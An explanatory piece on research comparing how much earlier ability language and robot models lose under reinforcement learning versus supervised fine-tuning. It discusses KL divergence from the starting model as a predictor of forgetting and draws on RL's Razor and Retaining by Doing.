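Training a model on a new task can damage its existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

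At similar performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp drops on the other benchmarks. The reinforcement learning runs used no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain their advantage.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model forgot more the further it moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. They needed hundreds of runs to test this, so they used a small three-layer network that classified images. The network learned to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

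Suppose the starting network, given an even digit, assigns a probability of 0.18 to each of the five even labels and the rest to odd labels. Raising each even label to 0.2 makes the network fully accurate, with a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" also makes it fully accurate, but with a divergence of 1.71 nats. Reinforcement learning tended towards solutions closer to the starting network because it strengthened answers that the network already gave.

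In the small image network, a quadratic function of the KL divergence, calculated with the two models swapped, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings (R² = 0.96). The ordinary divergence did almost as well, at 0.93, while the best measure of weight change reached only 0.58. For the language models, the swapped divergence had a lower R² of 0.71, which the researchers attribute to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy.

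Other tests support the idea that the behaviour a model ends up with matters more than the algorithm used to train it. When the researchers calculated the fully accurate labels closest to the image network's starting behaviour and used them for supervised training, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. On the chemistry questions, training the model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, which also learns from wrong ones.

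Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward finds the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that the possible policies have a convenient mathematical form, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It also assumes each round of training almost fully fits the policy's current successes before the next round begins. Small gradient steps don't fit them that closely, which is why the toy policy with methods A and B ended up using A so heavily.

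*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. GRPO again moved models less and caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less than others with a smaller one. The researchers estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so noise may account for part of the difference between the two studies.

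Neither result shows that raising β would protect a language model's earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly compared different training methods and learning rates. Nobody yet knows why moving further from the original model on one task damages performance on another, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β, their model still scored lower on reading tests than it had before. A developer who wants to keep an ability therefore still has to test for it.
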